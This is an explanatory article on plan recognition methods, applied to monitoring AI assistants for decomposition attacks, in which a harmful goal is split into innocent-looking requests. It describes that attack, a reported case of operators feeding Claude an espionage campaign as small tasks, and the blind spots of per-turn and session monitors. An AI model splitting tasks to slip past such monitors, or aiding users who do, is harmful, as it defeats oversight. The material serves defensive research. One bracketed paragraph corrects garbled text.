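# Recognizing a user's overall plan from separate requests to an AI assistant

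## What plan recognition is and why an assistant would need it

Plan recognition is inferring what someone is trying to achieve, and the steps they are taking to achieve it, from a partial record of what they do. Artificial intelligence researchers have studied it since the 1970s, mostly so that computers could follow stories and conversations or help people use software. It now matters for safety too, because a harmful project can reach an AI assistant as a series of requests, none of which looks harmful alone.

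Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, call this a decomposition attack and define it formally. A user has a harmful goal $h$ and sends the assistant sub-requests $q_1, \ldots, q_k$ that together accomplish $h$, though none does so alone. A filter that reads one request at a time can pass all of them, and each decision will look correct. In the harmful examples used in the paper, $k$ ranged from three to thirteen, with a median of seven. Such attacks also happen outside the laboratory. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, disclosed that human operators had given Claude a cyber-espionage campaign as "small, seemingly innocent tasks".

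### The problem as researchers define it

*The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) gave the definition that later work still starts from. An observer receives a sequence of actions by one actor and has to infer the actor's goal and also "to organize the action sequence in terms of a plan structure", which means working out which action serves which subgoal and how the subgoals serve the goal. The paper's own system, BELIEVER, was a psychological theory of how people make sense of what other people do. Kautz (1991) described plan recognition as the inverse of planning, since it works back from actions to a goal instead of starting with a goal and looking for actions. Working back is less certain because the same few actions usually fit several goals.

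In *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, Meneguzzi and Pereira give the modern form of the goal recognition problem as a tuple $\langle \Xi, s_0, \mathcal{G}, \Omega \rangle$. $\Xi$ is a model of the domain (which actions are possible and what each one changes), $s_0$ is the initial situation, $\mathcal{G}$ is a set of candidate goals, and $\Omega$ is the observation sequence, the ordered record of what the observer sees. That record is usually imperfect, with some steps missing and some entries wrong. In *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition*, Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues found that the output is commonly either a ranking of the candidate goals or a probability for each.

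*Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)* (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026) uses a teaching example in which Alice is making breakfast. She will have either coffee, which needs a mug and ground beans, or juice, which needs a glass and pressed oranges, and she will eat either a bagel or cereal. If she takes out a mug, coffee becomes more likely, but the relative likelihood of a bagel or cereal doesn't change.

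Most researchers assume that the true goal is in $\mathcal{G}$. This is reasonable for Alice's breakfast, but it is a strong assumption for an assistant open to the public. Pramod and colleagues reject the equivalent assumption for misuse because nobody can know all harmful intents in advance, so any written list of them is incomplete.

Mirsky and colleagues also point out that researchers have used the name "plan recognition" for at least three different problems. Activity recognition puts labels on noisy sensor data, such as deciding whether a stretch of football video shows a pass or a throw-in. Goal recognition, the narrower relative of plan recognition, infers only the goal, so its output is $P(G \mid \Omega)$, the probability of a goal given the observations. Plan recognition proper aims at $P(\pi \mid \Omega)$, where $\pi$ is a complete plan, including steps that the actor has yet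 to take. With a harmful project the difference is practical. A goal label gives a reason to worry. A plan also shows how far along the person is and what they still lack, and therefore whether the next answer would supply it. (Their own example of plan recognition is tracking intruders' progress through a computer network.)

Some researchers advise against using the term "intent recognition" altogether, because philosophers, soldiers and the general public mean different things by "intent". Safety researchers use "intent" anyway, mostly for what the planning literature calls a goal.

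### Whether the observed person cooperates

Plan recognition depends heavily on the observed person's attitude towards the observer. In keyhole recognition, the person doesn't know that anyone is inferring their goals, or doesn't care. In intended recognition, the person cooperates by acting in ways that are easy to understand. In adversarial recognition, the person is hostile to the inference. Meneguzzi and Pereira call this case "obstructed", by which they mean that the person knows about the observer and deliberately interferes.

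Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, in *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, call recognition adversarial when the observed agent's goals oppose the observer's, whether or not the agent hides anything. A thief who never notices the camera is therefore both an adversary and a keyhole case. The distinction between opposed goals and concealment matters because a method can handle the first well and fail on the second. They describe catching such an agent either by looking for behaviour already known to be suspect, such as leaving a suitcase behind in a crowd, or by looking for departures from normal behaviour.

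An assistant meets all of these people through the same text box and can't tell at the outset which kind it is dealing with. Most users want it to understand them. A few have a harmful project and don't try to hide it, and a few more expect a monitor (a separate model or program that reads the conversation and judges whether it is harmful) and write with that in mind. Most existing methods assume the keyhole case because, according to Meneguzzi and Pereira, the recognizer can then take every action at face value. They add that this assumption has left many of the best algorithms vulnerable to misdirection.

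### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to turn observations into a probability for each goal:

$$P(G \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(O \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

$P(G)$ is the prior, the probability of the goal before the evidence. $P(O \mid G)$ is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if the goal is $G$. $P(G \mid O)$ is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the evidence. The sum in the denominator runs over all candidate goals and makes the posteriors add up to one.

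Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the people who ask an assistant about home alarms are planning a burglary and 99% want to protect their own house. One of them asks when houses usually stand empty, which a burglar would ask with probability 0.20 and a homeowner with probability 0.05. The posterior probability that this person is planning a burglary is $0.01 \times 0.20$ divided by $(0.01 \times 0.20 + 0.99 \times 0.05)$, or about 3.9%. The person is still almost certainly a homeowner, although a burglar is four times as likely to ask the question.

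Now let three more requests arrive, each also four times as likely from a burglar. The posterior climbs to 13.9%, then 39.3%, then 72.1%. This is the whole case for looking at the series. No single request moved the odds by more than a factor of four, and together they moved them by 256. (The prior still matters a great deal: start from one burglar in ten thousand and the same four requests get only to 2.5%.)

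This calculation is easy to get wrong in two ways. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the requests are independent given the goal, and real requests aren't, because one question leads to the next. The result also depends on which candidate explanations are included. If we add crime novelists, who make up 1% of the askers and ask the same questions as burglars, the posterior for burglary after four requests drops from 72% to 42%, even though the evidence is the same.

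### How requests differ from actions

Planning researchers developed these methods to infer plans from actions, or from the changes that actions make in the world. Requests are weaker evidence. Alice can't pour coffee she hasn't made, so the order of her actions is informative. But she can ask about pouring before she asks about grinding, and she can ask about both without making coffee.

The assistant also sees only what the person asks for, not what they do with the answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, says that in software other developers build on those models, the assistant has no way of knowing whether a separate end user exists, or how its messages relate to what that user does or sees. In terms of the formal definition, any step the person takes elsewhere is a missing observation. The assistant misses less when it works as an agent, sending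 the emails and running the code itself, because its own record then includes those steps of the plan.

People also ask the same thing for different reasons. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests how language models handle this, using 805 prompts in 115 sets. Each set presents one task in a benign version, a malicious version and a dual-use version that could serve either purpose, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. The model that generated the prompts often made the dual-use ones too innocent or too malicious, so the procedure needed a separate stage to correct them.

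OpenAI has partly stopped training its models to guess a user's intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material to o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse according to a prompt's apparent intent. The model answered one in full and refused the other. They trained later models on the safety of the reply instead. Each reply gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product $h \cdot s$, so an unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is. In their experiments, this made answers to dual-use prompts safer.

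Testing each reply on its own seems to be the best available way for an assistant to avoid being too cautious or too trusting with a single request. But it does not cover a project split across several requests, where every reply can pass the test even though the replies together cause harm.

[Correction to the paragraph above, which came out garbled. It should read: "For a single request this removes much of the guessing. It does not reach a project split into parts, where every reply can pass the test and the harm lies in the sum."]

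The user's goals still affect how the model responds. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the model refuses to give a user who states a clear intent to do harm even general information that it would give to anyone else.

An assistant has one advantage over someone watching Alice through a keyhole: it can ask. OpenAI instructs its models to put clarifying questions where the user's intent is unclear, though not trivial ones, and to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. The answer to such a question is evidence too, but it is evidence that the user chooses. An honest user's answer may settle the matter, while a dishonest user can simply give a false reason. (These instructions date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision in August 2026 and list no change on these points.)

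An assistant infers users' plans and asks clarifying questions mainly to give ordinary help. Israel and Sidner (1981) observed in *Recognizing Intended Meaning and Speakers' Plans* that speakers often just state a goal and expect a response that meets it, so the listener has to work out the plan. Someone who asks how to convert a spreadsheet, then how to merge two address lists, then how to print labels is probably sending out invitations, and an assistant that recognizes this can mention a step they forgot. OpenAI asks its models to consider users' long-term goals, but not to pursue goals the users never stated. Wrongly guessing that a homeowner is planning a burglary does more harm than wrongly guessing that someone is sending invitations, because it treats the homeowner as a criminal rather than just making an answer slightly less useful.

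### Turn, session and account

How much of a series of requests an observer can see depends on whether it reads a turn, a session or an account. A turn is one message and its reply, a session is one conversation, and an account is all the conversations under one user identity.

*TRACE* (2026), a scheme for rating conversations with adversarial users, shows how a single turn can be judged differently from the whole session. At its third level, the turns together show that the conversation is heading somewhere harmful, but a natural and helpful answer to the current turn would contain nothing harmful. At the fourth level, a natural answer to the current turn would itself be harmful, however the request is framed. A monitor that reads only single turns has some chance of detecting the harm at the fourth level but almost no chance at the third.

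An assistant may not see the whole session. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, so the early requests that would explain a later one may be missing. Requests spread over several sessions are visible together only at the account level, and an account may represent more than one person. A developer's account, for example, may include requests from thousands of users of a product.

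### Precision, recall and false positive rate

Three figures describe how well a monitor does. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. If 100 of 10,000 sessions are harmful, and a monitor flags 80 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, its recall is 80%, its false positive rate is 5%, and its precision is 80 out of 575, or about 14%.

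Monitors commonly produce a suspicion score, and the operator sets the threshold for flagging a case. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. Recall is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold, and Pramod and colleagues report recall with the false positive rate held below 10%. They avoid the F1 score, a popular average of precision and recall, because it changes with the proportion of harmful cases, and misuse is rare in real traffic but not in a benchmark built to study it.

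A monitor's false-positive rate also depends on whether you count it per turn or per session. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of harmless twenty-turn sessions.

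## Matching requests against a library of known plans

The oldest way to connect separate requests is to list in advance the plans that people might be following, then check which of them the requests fit. This list is called a plan library. *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms through Standard Libraries* (Mirsky, Galun and colleagues, 2018) defines a plan library as a tuple $\langle B, C, G, R \rangle$. $B$ is a set of basic actions, which the observer can see. $C$ is a set of complex actions, which consist of other actions, and $G$ is the subset of $C$ that a person might have as a goal. $R$ is a set of recipes, each of which breaks one complex action into smaller actions and specifies which of them must come before others.

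The system explains a person's actions by building a tree from the library's recipes. The goal is at the top, the recipes branch down from it, and every observed action must match a leaf. Leaves that match no observation are steps the person hasn't taken yet or took unobserved.

### The plan behind a question

Someone asks where the nearest service station is, and the reply is "It's closed". This doesn't answer the literal question, but it is helpful because the listener has guessed that the person wants to buy petrol there. Allen and Perrault, in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, treated utterances as actions that affect the world as other actions do. A listener can therefore look for a plan in which the question is one step.

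Their best-known system, which they described in full in 1980, acted as the clerk at a railway station's information booth. Its input was the literal meaning of one sentence from a passenger, and it allowed for two possible goals, boarding a train or meeting one. The program worked upwards from the sentence (someone who wants to know a departure time may want to be on the train when it leaves) and downwards from both goals until the two lines of reasoning met. Then it searched the resulting plan for obstacles, meaning anything the passenger needed to know and apparently didn't. A passenger who asked when the Montreal train left was told both the time and the gate, because boarding the train required finding the gate.

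This worked because, as assumed, passengers at the booth wanted one of two things and were happy for the clerk to work out which.

In the 1980s Sandra Carberry extended the approach from one question to a series, such as a student asking a university about courses and degrees. The system modeled the student's plan so far as a tree of goals and subgoals, with a marker on the part under discussion. Each new question suggested several possible subgoals, and the system attached the one that fitted best near the marker. It could therefore interpret the same question about a course differently depending on what the student had asked before. A session-level monitor has to do the same with requests. Carberry also wrote about the danger that the model would differ from the student's real plan. This danger is serious for any such system, because an early wrong guess becomes the context for interpreting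 everything that follows.

Kautz identified a more basic weakness in the rules behind such systems. Boarding a train involves finding out when it leaves. The systems reversed this fact to infer that a person who asks about departures may be boarding a train, which is only a guess. Rules of this kind, he wrote, "generate staggering numbers of possible plans", and the formal theory does not specify which rules to apply or when to stop.

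### The smallest explanation and the most probable one

In *Generalized Plan Recognition* (1986), Kautz and Allen proposed looking for the smallest set of top-level goals that "covers" the observed actions, meaning that every action is a step towards at least one of those goals.

In *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (a 1999 conference paper, reissued in 2013), Goldman, Geib and Miller illustrate the rule with an imaginary space station. Its operator may want more electrical power, more oxygen or a higher temperature. One way to get power is to open access panel 1 and start generator B. One way to get oxygen is to take those two steps and then start the oxygen generator. If the operator opens the panel and starts generator B, the smallest explanation is a single goal, either power or oxygen. If the operator then checks the temperature, no single goal explains all three actions, so the recognizer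 has to assume two.

This method is attractive because its conclusions follow by deduction. As Kautz presents it, they are exactly what the observations justify, given the recognizer's knowledge and some explicit "closed world" assumptions. The important assumption here is that the library contains every plan that exists.

Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman objected that the size of an explanation is a poor guide to its truth. Power and oxygen tie in the example because each is a single goal, and they would still tie if operators wanted power every day and oxygen once a year. *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) instead uses a knowledge base of general facts to build a Bayesian network, which represents how the probabilities of different claims depend on one another, and then computes which plans are most probable. Charniak and Goldman raised the objection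 again in a longer paper in 1993. According to Goldman and colleagues, Bayesian inference still favours the smaller explanation when the goals are equally likely, and it also separates explanations of equal size that differ in probability.

The objection is more serious for misuse detection, because the explanation with the fewest goals can be the harmful one. Suppose a user asks how door locks work and later asks how to tell whether anyone is at home. Burglary explains both questions, while an innocent explanation needs two goals, such as an interest in locks and a job delivering parcels. Kautz and Allen's rule therefore selects burglary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one user in 50 is interested in locks, one in 100 delivers parcels, and one in 100,000 is a burglar. If the two innocent goals are independent, one user in 5,000 has both, so the innocent pair is twenty times as probable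 as burglary, provided that each explanation makes the questions equally likely. A monitor that looks for a single plan behind all of a user's requests will regularly make this mistake.

### Following a plan while someone carries it out

Goldman and colleagues thought that earlier methods had a common fault. They treated a plan as a diagram to match and ignored the fact that someone is carrying it out over time. Their own model starts from how a person acts:

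1. The person adopts one or more goals and picks a method for each.
2. These choices determine the *pending set*, which contains every basic action that the person could take next. At the start it holds only the opening steps of the chosen plans.
3. The person takes one action from the pending set.
4. That action leaves the set, and any actions it has made possible enter. The person then chooses again from the new set.

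To recognize a plan, the program runs this process forwards for each combination of goals and methods. It discards every run that doesn't produce the observed actions in the observed order. Each surviving run is an explanation, and the program gives it a weight. Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognition plan/goal abandonment*, a patent application for a system to protect industrial plants and computer networks, write the weight of an explanation $e$ as

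$$w(e) = \prod_i P(g_i)\;\prod_j \frac{1}{|M_j|}\;\prod_k \frac{1}{|PS_k|}$$

Here $P(g_i)$ is the prior probability of each goal in the explanation, $|M_j|$ is the number of methods available at each point where the person had to choose one, and $|PS_k|$ is the size of the pending set at step $k$. The last factor assumes that the person is equally likely to take any pending action. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the explanations that contain it, divided by the total weight of all explanations. (The formula leaves out a factor of $1 - P(g)$ for each goal that the person did not adopt. This makes little difference when every goal is rare.)

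The pending set lets the program draw inferences from actions the operator hasn't taken. In the space station example, Goldman and colleagues give each of the three goals a prior of 50%. After the operator has opened panel 1 and started generator B, the probabilities of power and oxygen are both 64%. (They can add up to more than 100% because the operator may want both.) The operator then checks the temperature and turns up the thermostat. Neither action relates to power or oxygen, but the probability of power rises to 74% and then 83%, while that of oxygen falls to 48% and then 31%. If the operator were making oxygen, starting the oxygen generator would have been pending both times, but the operator chose another action each time. The earlier systems could not draw this inference because they could not represent an action that hasn't happened yet.

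In a conversation, the same reasoning should lower suspicion of a user who asked for two parts of a dangerous project and then talked about other things for twenty turns. But the reasoning is weaker here, because the user may have taken the missing step where the assistant couldn't see it.

The model also suits assistants because it allows for people doing things for their own sake. Space station operators sometimes glance at the temperature for no particular reason. If the library includes temperature checks only as a step in raising the temperature, a single glance implies that the operator is raising it. If the library also includes idle checks, the probabilities of the two explanations stay in proportion to their priors. People likewise ask assistants questions out of curiosity, and a system whose library leaves this out will interpret every such question as part of a larger plan.

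The other feature is that the system's own help doesn't count as evidence of what the person wants. Suppose two plans both begin with action $a$, after which one continues with $b$ and the other with $d$. Once a person has done $a$, each plan has a probability of 67%. If the person then does $b$, the plan containing $b$ becomes certain and the other drops to 33%. If the *system* does $b$ for the person, both probabilities stay at 67%, but the step after $b$ enters the pending set because the person can now do it. The same reasoning applies when an AI assistant volunteers more than the user asked for. A capability inventory (a running list of the potentially harmful components a user has obtained, in effect a modern plan library) should therefore record whether the user requested each item.

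### Inferring steps that nobody saw

The space station model assumes that the observer sees every action. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, Geib and Goldman (2001) dropped this assumption because a hostile person will not let an observer see everything. Their example is a small library of plans for intruding into a computer network. The goal *theft* has five steps: *recon* (look for weaknesses), *break-in* (get into the system), *gain-root* (get full control of it), *steal* (take the data) and *clean* (remove the traces). The goal *vandalism* also uses *recon*, *break-in* and *clean*, but its distinctive step is *mod-webpage* (deface a web page). *Recon* can also serve a third goal, *info*.

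Suppose the defenders observe only *gain-root* and then *mod-webpage*. No plan for a single goal includes both steps, so the intruder is probably pursuing theft and vandalism together. Both steps also require an earlier *recon* and *break-in*, which nobody reported. Geib and Goldman call an observed step "unenabled" when the actions that make it possible are missing from the record. Unenabled steps are more informative than ordinary ones because they are also evidence of the missing actions.

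A system can also infer an unobserved action from its effects. If an intruder runs *clean* unnoticed, a later report of *deleted-logs* still implies that *clean* took place. Geib and Goldman knew of no earlier plan recognition system that used such reports. In a conversation, the closest equivalent is what users mention or paste in. An error message from a half-finished program shows that someone has already written part of it, even if they never asked the assistant for help with it.

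For example, given the observations *break-in* and *deleted-logs* and a limit of three unseen actions, the program finds nine possible traces, or complete sequences of seen and unseen actions. Every trace must include a *recon* before the break-in and a *clean* between the break-in and the deleted logs, which leaves room for at most one more unseen action.

| Unseen action beyond *recon* and *clean* | Number of traces | Goals that fit |
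|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Theft or vandalism |
| A second *recon* | 4 | Any two goals at once |
| *gain-root* | 2 | Theft |
| *mod-webpage* | 2 | Vandalism |

*gain-root* and *mod-webpage* have two traces each because the library allows those steps to come either before or after the cleaning. Theft and vandalism have the same number of explanations, and nothing else in the example favours either, so the program rates them equally likely. A combination of *info* with one of them is much less likely.

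The program has inferred two hidden steps but still can't identify the intruder's goal, because the two plans share all three steps it has observed or inferred with certainty (*recon*, *break-in* and *clean*). Only *gain-root*, *steal* or *mod-webpage* would distinguish the plans, and by the time a defender sees *steal*, it is too late to prevent the theft.

The assumed limit of three unseen actions affects the conclusions. With a limit of two, a defender who sees only *break-in* can be sure that the intruder hasn't yet reached *steal*, the fourth step. Without any limit, the program could keep adding hidden actions forever. In the patent application, Geib and Goldman replace the limit with a probability. For each unseen action, the program multiplies the explanation's weight by the chance that someone could take that action unnoticed, and it drops the explanation once the product of these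 chances falls below a threshold. Their 2001 paper gives the example of a computer's owner, who may well miss a scan for openings but is much more likely to notice the computer being knocked offline.

Geib and Goldman also assumed that every report is true and in the right order. They acknowledged that this is doubtful with hostile people, and suggested adding a standard model of noisy observations.

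The inference from unenabled steps is much weaker for requests than for observed actions. Observing *gain-root* proves that a break-in happened, but a person may ask about *gain-root* only because they read about it in a novel.

### Several goals at once, and goals that people give up

People rarely finish one project before starting the next. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a cook who puts water on for pasta and chops vegetables for a salad while it heats. Interleaved plans like these are easy to track with the pending set because it can hold steps from several plans. When the space station operator opens panel 1 and then checks the temperature, the model assigns a 47% probability to each of two next steps, starting generator B and turning up the thermostat.

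Matching is difficult because there are so many possible explanations. Each new action may continue any open plan or begin a new one, and the system has to list every possibility. Allowing for unseen actions makes the list longer. In the patent application, Geib and Goldman describe a home in which answering the phone, feeding the dog and eating all begin with going to the kitchen. If the system observes only someone picking up the receiver, but allows for up to two unseen trips to the kitchen, it already has seven explanations.

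Mirsky and colleagues measured this growth by running two algorithms on the same libraries. The first, PHATT (Probabilistic Hostile Agent Task Tracker), is the later version of Geib and Goldman's program. It builds each explanation separately and extends all of them with every new observation. The second, Symbolic Behavior Recognition (SBR), by Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, lays out all the plans once in a single structure and marks on it when each observed action occurred. On a library for software that teaches schoolchildren statistics, SBR produced 2 explanations for a sequence of four actions, while PHATT produced 6,000.

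That comparison exaggerates the usual difference because recipes in the statistics library can contain themselves. This lets PHATT build plans of any depth, whereas SBR outputs only the plans it laid out at the start. SBR also cannot represent interleaved plans, though in 800 runs, mostly on artificial libraries, this made it miss an explanation only twice. The effect of depth probably matters more for large libraries. Recognition was harder for both algorithms when a library had more levels between goal and basic action, and no other property of a library had this effect. A serious harmful project is likely to have many such levels.

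A recognizer that never closes a plan accumulates plans that users have abandoned, and wastes time looking for their next steps. This can also be unfair to an assistant's users, since someone who dropped an idea months ago would remain under suspicion for it. In *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, Geib and Goldman (2003) described recognizing abandonment as an open problem and a significant obstacle to using these methods in real systems.

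In their patent application, Geib and Goldman explain why the direct solution takes too much computation. After any action, a person with $n$ open goals may have given up any combination of them, so the program must consider $2^n$ possible sets of remaining goals instead of one. With ten open goals, that is 1,024 possibilities after a single observation. The program would also need estimates of how likely people are to abandon each goal, which are hard to get. Some earlier systems relied on users to report that they had given up a goal, but Geib and Goldman doubted that users would always answer honestly.

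They looked instead for silence that is hard to explain. If the person still has goal $g$, steps towards it should turn up from time to time. The probability that none does between times $s$ and $t$ is

$$P(\text{no step towards } g) = \prod_{i=s}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{m_{g,i}}{|PS_i|}\right)$$

where $m_{g,i}$ is the number of pending actions at time $i$ that would advance $g$. When this probability falls below a threshold that the operator has chosen, the program marks the goal as abandoned and removes its steps from the pending set.

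How quickly that happens depends on how much else the person could be doing. If one of two pending actions serves the goal, the probability falls below 5% after five unrelated actions; if only one of twenty does, it takes 59. With a general-purpose assistant, the pending actions include almost anything a person might ask, so even a long run of unrelated requests is very weak evidence that they have given up on the goal.

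### Listing suspicious plans or listing normal ones

The intruder library contains only intruders' goals, so a system administrator who tests the company's own network for weaknesses and clears out old logs will look like a thief or a vandal.

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka describe two ways of catching an adversary. Suspicious plan recognition needs a library that includes hostile plans, as the intruder library does. The algorithm has to rank the possible explanations, because a hostile plan and an ordinary one will often both fit the observations. Anomalous plan recognition needs a library that contains only normal behaviour. It raises an alarm when no plan in the library explains the observations, which it can determine without calculating probabilities.

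The choice between matching known plans and looking for anomalies depends mostly on what people know about the adversary. Experts can describe a fight between a few people well enough to write rules for recognizing it from signs such as sudden limb movements and people getting too close to each other. But there are very few recorded examples of attacks on airport terminals, and nobody can list in advance everything an attacker might do. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka think looking for anomalies is more natural for such attacks.

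Both approaches have weaknesses. Hostile plans are rare, so a system that ranks explanations by probability will normally put the ordinary one on top. Taking unlikely explanations seriously produces many false alarms, but ignoring them means missing the hostile plan. To address this, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka rank explanations by their expected harm to the observer. A close match to a hostile plan is a reason for confidence, but there is no generally accepted way to measure how badly something fails to match a library of normal plans, so it is hard to know how worrying an anomaly is. The observer also can't tell from an anomaly what the person is trying to do.

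One system uses two programs. The first, a fast symbolic recognizer, checks whether the behaviour fits any known plan and reports an anomaly if it doesn't. Behaviour that fits a plan goes to the second program, which looks for dangerous explanations among the plausible ones.

### Why open conversation defeats the library

Both uses of a library require it to be complete, containing either all hostile behaviour or all normal behaviour. This is reasonable for a railway booth with two goals or a university with a printed list of courses, but unrealistic for a general assistant. Any list of harmful plans has gaps, as Pramod and colleagues pointed out. The people who compile it may not notice them, because a recognizer that treats its library as complete will confidently assign a new plan to the nearest old one. A list of normal plans is no easier to write, because people use assistants for obscure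 hobbies, unusual jobs and things they have just invented, all of which would be flagged as anomalies. A harmful project that consists of ordinary requests, meanwhile, may not be flagged.

A more serious problem than an incomplete library is that most steps in a harmful plan also belong to many harmless ones. A single request rules out the plans that don't contain it but leaves the rest about as likely relative to each other as before, so a request that fits a thousand plans is weak evidence of which one the person is following.

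The best argument for using a library is that several requests together should narrow the possible plans quickly, but the narrowing is limited because different plans often share the same group of steps. Suppose a library holds 100,000 plans and any given request fits 1% of them. If the requests were unrelated, one would leave 1,000 plans, two would leave 10, and three would usually leave only the plan the person was following. In practice, the requests that occur together in a burglary also occur together in a locksmith's training, a security inspection and a crime novel. These legitimate plans remain possible along with the burglary, and the difference between them is often something the person does after leaving the conversation.

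A library of requests also loses most of the benefit of its ordering rules, because people can ask about steps in any order. A recipe may permit only one sequence of five steps, but people can ask about them in 120 orders. The intruder example relied heavily on the ordering rules, which showed that there must have been a *recon* and kept the number of traces down to nine.

A library is still useful when someone has designed the task and knows how people normally carry it out, as with an assistant that only handles insurance claims. It can also work for a short list of very serious harms, if experts know the necessary steps and some of those steps have few innocent uses. Even then, someone has to decide which step a sentence in ordinary English corresponds to, whereas the observations in the intruder example are already labelled.

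## Inferring a goal from the costs of the plans that lead to it

The main problem with a plan library is that it can omit plans its writers didn't think of. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) avoids this by replacing the library with a planner, a program that takes a starting situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The observer still has to list the candidate goals, but the planner works out the plans when the recognizer needs them.

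The method assumes that people don't take detours, so a goal explains someone's actions exactly when those actions are part of a lowest-cost plan for reaching it. Every action has a cost. In most of the examples that cost is 1, so the lowest-cost plan is the shortest one.

In one example, someone is rebuilding a single stack of six lettered blocks into a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". An observer sees three of the moves: the builder takes T off A, takes R off E, and picks T up again. The shortest plan for each word takes 14 moves. If the plan has to include the three observed moves, "tray" still takes 14 but the other two words take more, so the builder must be spelling "tray".

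In larger tests with about 20 candidate words, an average of ten words were still possible after the observer had seen a tenth of the moves, and two after half of the moves. But this version of the method can only keep a goal or discard it. If the observer sees the builder make one unnecessary move, the method discards the true goal, because no shortest plan for that goal includes the move.

### Turning extra cost into a probability

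A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced this yes-or-no test with a probability. For each candidate goal $G$ and observation sequence $O$, the planner runs twice. One run finds $c(G, O)$, the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$ that includes all the observed actions in order. The other finds $c(G, \overline{O})$, the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference is

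$$\Delta(G, O) = c(G, O) - c(G, \overline{O})$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the observed actions are a detour for someone who wants $G$, while a negative $\Delta$ means avoiding them would be a detour.

(An ordinary planner has no input for observations, so Ramírez and Geffner write them into the problem. Each observed action switches on a marker, but only if the marker for the previous observed action is already on. A plan that reaches the goal with the last marker on must include all the observations in order, and a plan that reaches it with the last marker off must not.)

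They then assume that people are exponentially less likely to choose a plan the more it costs:

$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\overline{O} \mid G)} = e^{-\beta \Delta(G, O)}$$

The two probabilities on the left add up to one, which gives the likelihood, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$P(G \mid O) = \alpha \, P(G) \, \frac{e^{-\beta \Delta(G, O)}}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta(G, O)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is whatever number makes the posteriors of all the candidate goals add up to one.

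Their main example is a walk across an 11-by-11 grid. The walker starts in the middle of the bottom row and may be heading for any of six cells, A to F. Horizontal and vertical moves cost 1, and diagonal moves cost $\sqrt{2}$. The walker wanders so much that the path doesn't fit a shortest route to any of the six cells, so the 2009 method would reject all six as goals.

After step 6, the minimum cost of a route to A is $7 + 3\sqrt{2}$ if the route includes the observed moves and $1 + 5\sqrt{2}$ if it doesn't, so $\Delta$ is about 3.17. For C, $\Delta$ is about 0.83. With $\beta = 1$, the observed moves have a probability of about 0.04 if the walker is going to A and 0.30 if the walker is going to C. Neither goal explains the path well, but C explains it much better than A does. The walker was actually going to E, which became the only likely goal by step 11.

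The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the observer expects people to avoid extra cost. Suppose A and C were the only candidates and equally likely beforehand. After step 6, the same evidence would give C a posterior of 53% with $\beta = 0.1$, 88% with $\beta = 1$ and 99.9% with $\beta = 3$. Masters and Sardina (2019) explain in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* that $\beta$ also reflects how far the observer trusts that the other person counts costs in the same way. When $\beta$ is near zero, the costs hardly matter and the posteriors stay close to the priors.

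Ramírez and Geffner compare a plan with the lowest-cost plan that *avoids* the observations, not with the lowest-cost plan overall. They justify this with a walker who can't move diagonally and whose first move is upwards. Goal M is straight ahead, while L and R are ahead but off to the sides. Moving up first adds nothing to the cost of reaching any of them. But someone going to L or R could have started sideways at no extra cost, while someone going to M would have needed a detour. The upward move is therefore more likely if the goal is M, so observing it should raise M's probability. On an open grid the detour adds two moves, so with $\beta = 1$ and equal priors M gets 47%, and L and R get 27% each.

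The formula is an approximation because it uses only the best plan of each kind and ignores how many there are. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one contains the observed actions, those actions should have a probability of 25%, but the formula gives 50%. The error matters little when one plan costs clearly less than the rest, but it becomes serious when a person could choose among thousands of plans of equal cost.

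### How well the planner method works

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains: spelling words with blocks, moving keys around a grid, delivering packages, attacking computer servers, following a student around a campus, and preparing meals. They built the last three from other researchers' plan libraries, including one by Geib and Goldman on network intrusion. In *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016, written in 2009), Ramírez and Geffner showed that plan libraries can in general be translated into planning problems, so the planner method covers everything the library method does.

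The recognizer saw 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the actions in a hidden plan. With a planner guaranteed to find the lowest-cost plans, the true goal always ranked first, alone or tied, once the recognizer saw at least half of the actions. At 10%, it ranked first in 75% to 100% of problems, depending on the domain, but often in a tie. In the blocks domain, an average of six of the 20 words shared first place. The server attacks were easier. At 10%, an average of 1.8 of the 15 goals shared first place, and the true goal was always among them.

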